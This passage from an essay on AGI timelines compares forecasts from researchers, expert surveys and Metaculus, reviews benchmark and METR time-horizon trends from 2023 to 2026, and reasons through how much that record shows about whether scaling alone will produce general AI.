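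The crowd on Metaculus, a forecasting website, expects AGI much sooner. In late July 2026, the median forecast from about 1,800 people for the first "weakly general" AI was August 2028. The median for the first general AI system, which also has to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, was October 2032. These definitions are in some respects easier to meet than the institute's, which partly explains the gap between 2032 and 2050.

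Counting every forecast from the start of 2022, around when training runs passed the brain-lifetime threshold, makes them easier to compare:

| Forecast | What it dates | Date | Years after threshold | Reason for the wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | human-level AI | 2034 at the earliest | 12 or more | missing method |
| Byrnes | the next kind of AI | 2030 to 2050 | 8 to 28 | missing method |
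| Erdil | all remote work automated | about 2045 | 23 | too little compute and data |
| Experts | AGI, if before 2100 | 2050 | 28 | varies by person |
| Superforecasters | AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 25 | varies by person |
| Metaculus | first general AI system | 2032 | 11 | varies by person |

None of these dates implies that capability will lag compute by thirty years, even in the rows where a missing method causes the wait. The experts' dates come closest to implying it, but some of the experts may expect a shortage of compute, as Erdil does.

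### What the record since 2023 can test

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 (GPT-4, March 2023) to about 142 (OpenAI's o1, December 2024), 150 (GPT-5, August 2025) and 167 (GPT-6 Astra, September 2026). Epoch AI found that the best score rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before.

METR's measurements show the same trend. In its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), GPT-4 succeeded half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 3.5 minutes, and GPT-5 on tasks that take about 3.5 hours. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the task length doubled at least eight times in three years.

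Training compute grew about 25-fold between GPT-4 and Grok 4, and better methods and data also contributed to progress. Progress did not stall between 2023 and 2026, so anyone whose forecast depends on a stall now has to place it later. The Forecasting Research Institute concluded that recent benchmark results suggest the typical expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The record is much weaker evidence about whether an ability is missing. Suppose AGI requires ten abilities, and more compute supplies nine of them but never the tenth. The average score across all ten would still rise from 0% to 90%, and for most of that time the rise would look just like steady progress towards AGI. Even a test of the right skill can mislead. For example, the model with the impossible map of New York gave almost perfect directions.

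LeCun and Byrnes could both have expected scores to rise. If the observed rise was 90% likely assuming scale is enough, and 80% likely assuming something is missing, a person who started with even odds should now see a 53% chance that scale is enough. Someone who thought a missing ability would have kept scores low should change their mind much more.

If AI were missing an ability, it would keep failing at some task while its scores on others rose. Running a company, Byrnes's example, could be such a task because it requires planning, learning from mistakes and dealing with people over several years. But the test is slow, and a model might fail it simply because it couldn't get a bank account.
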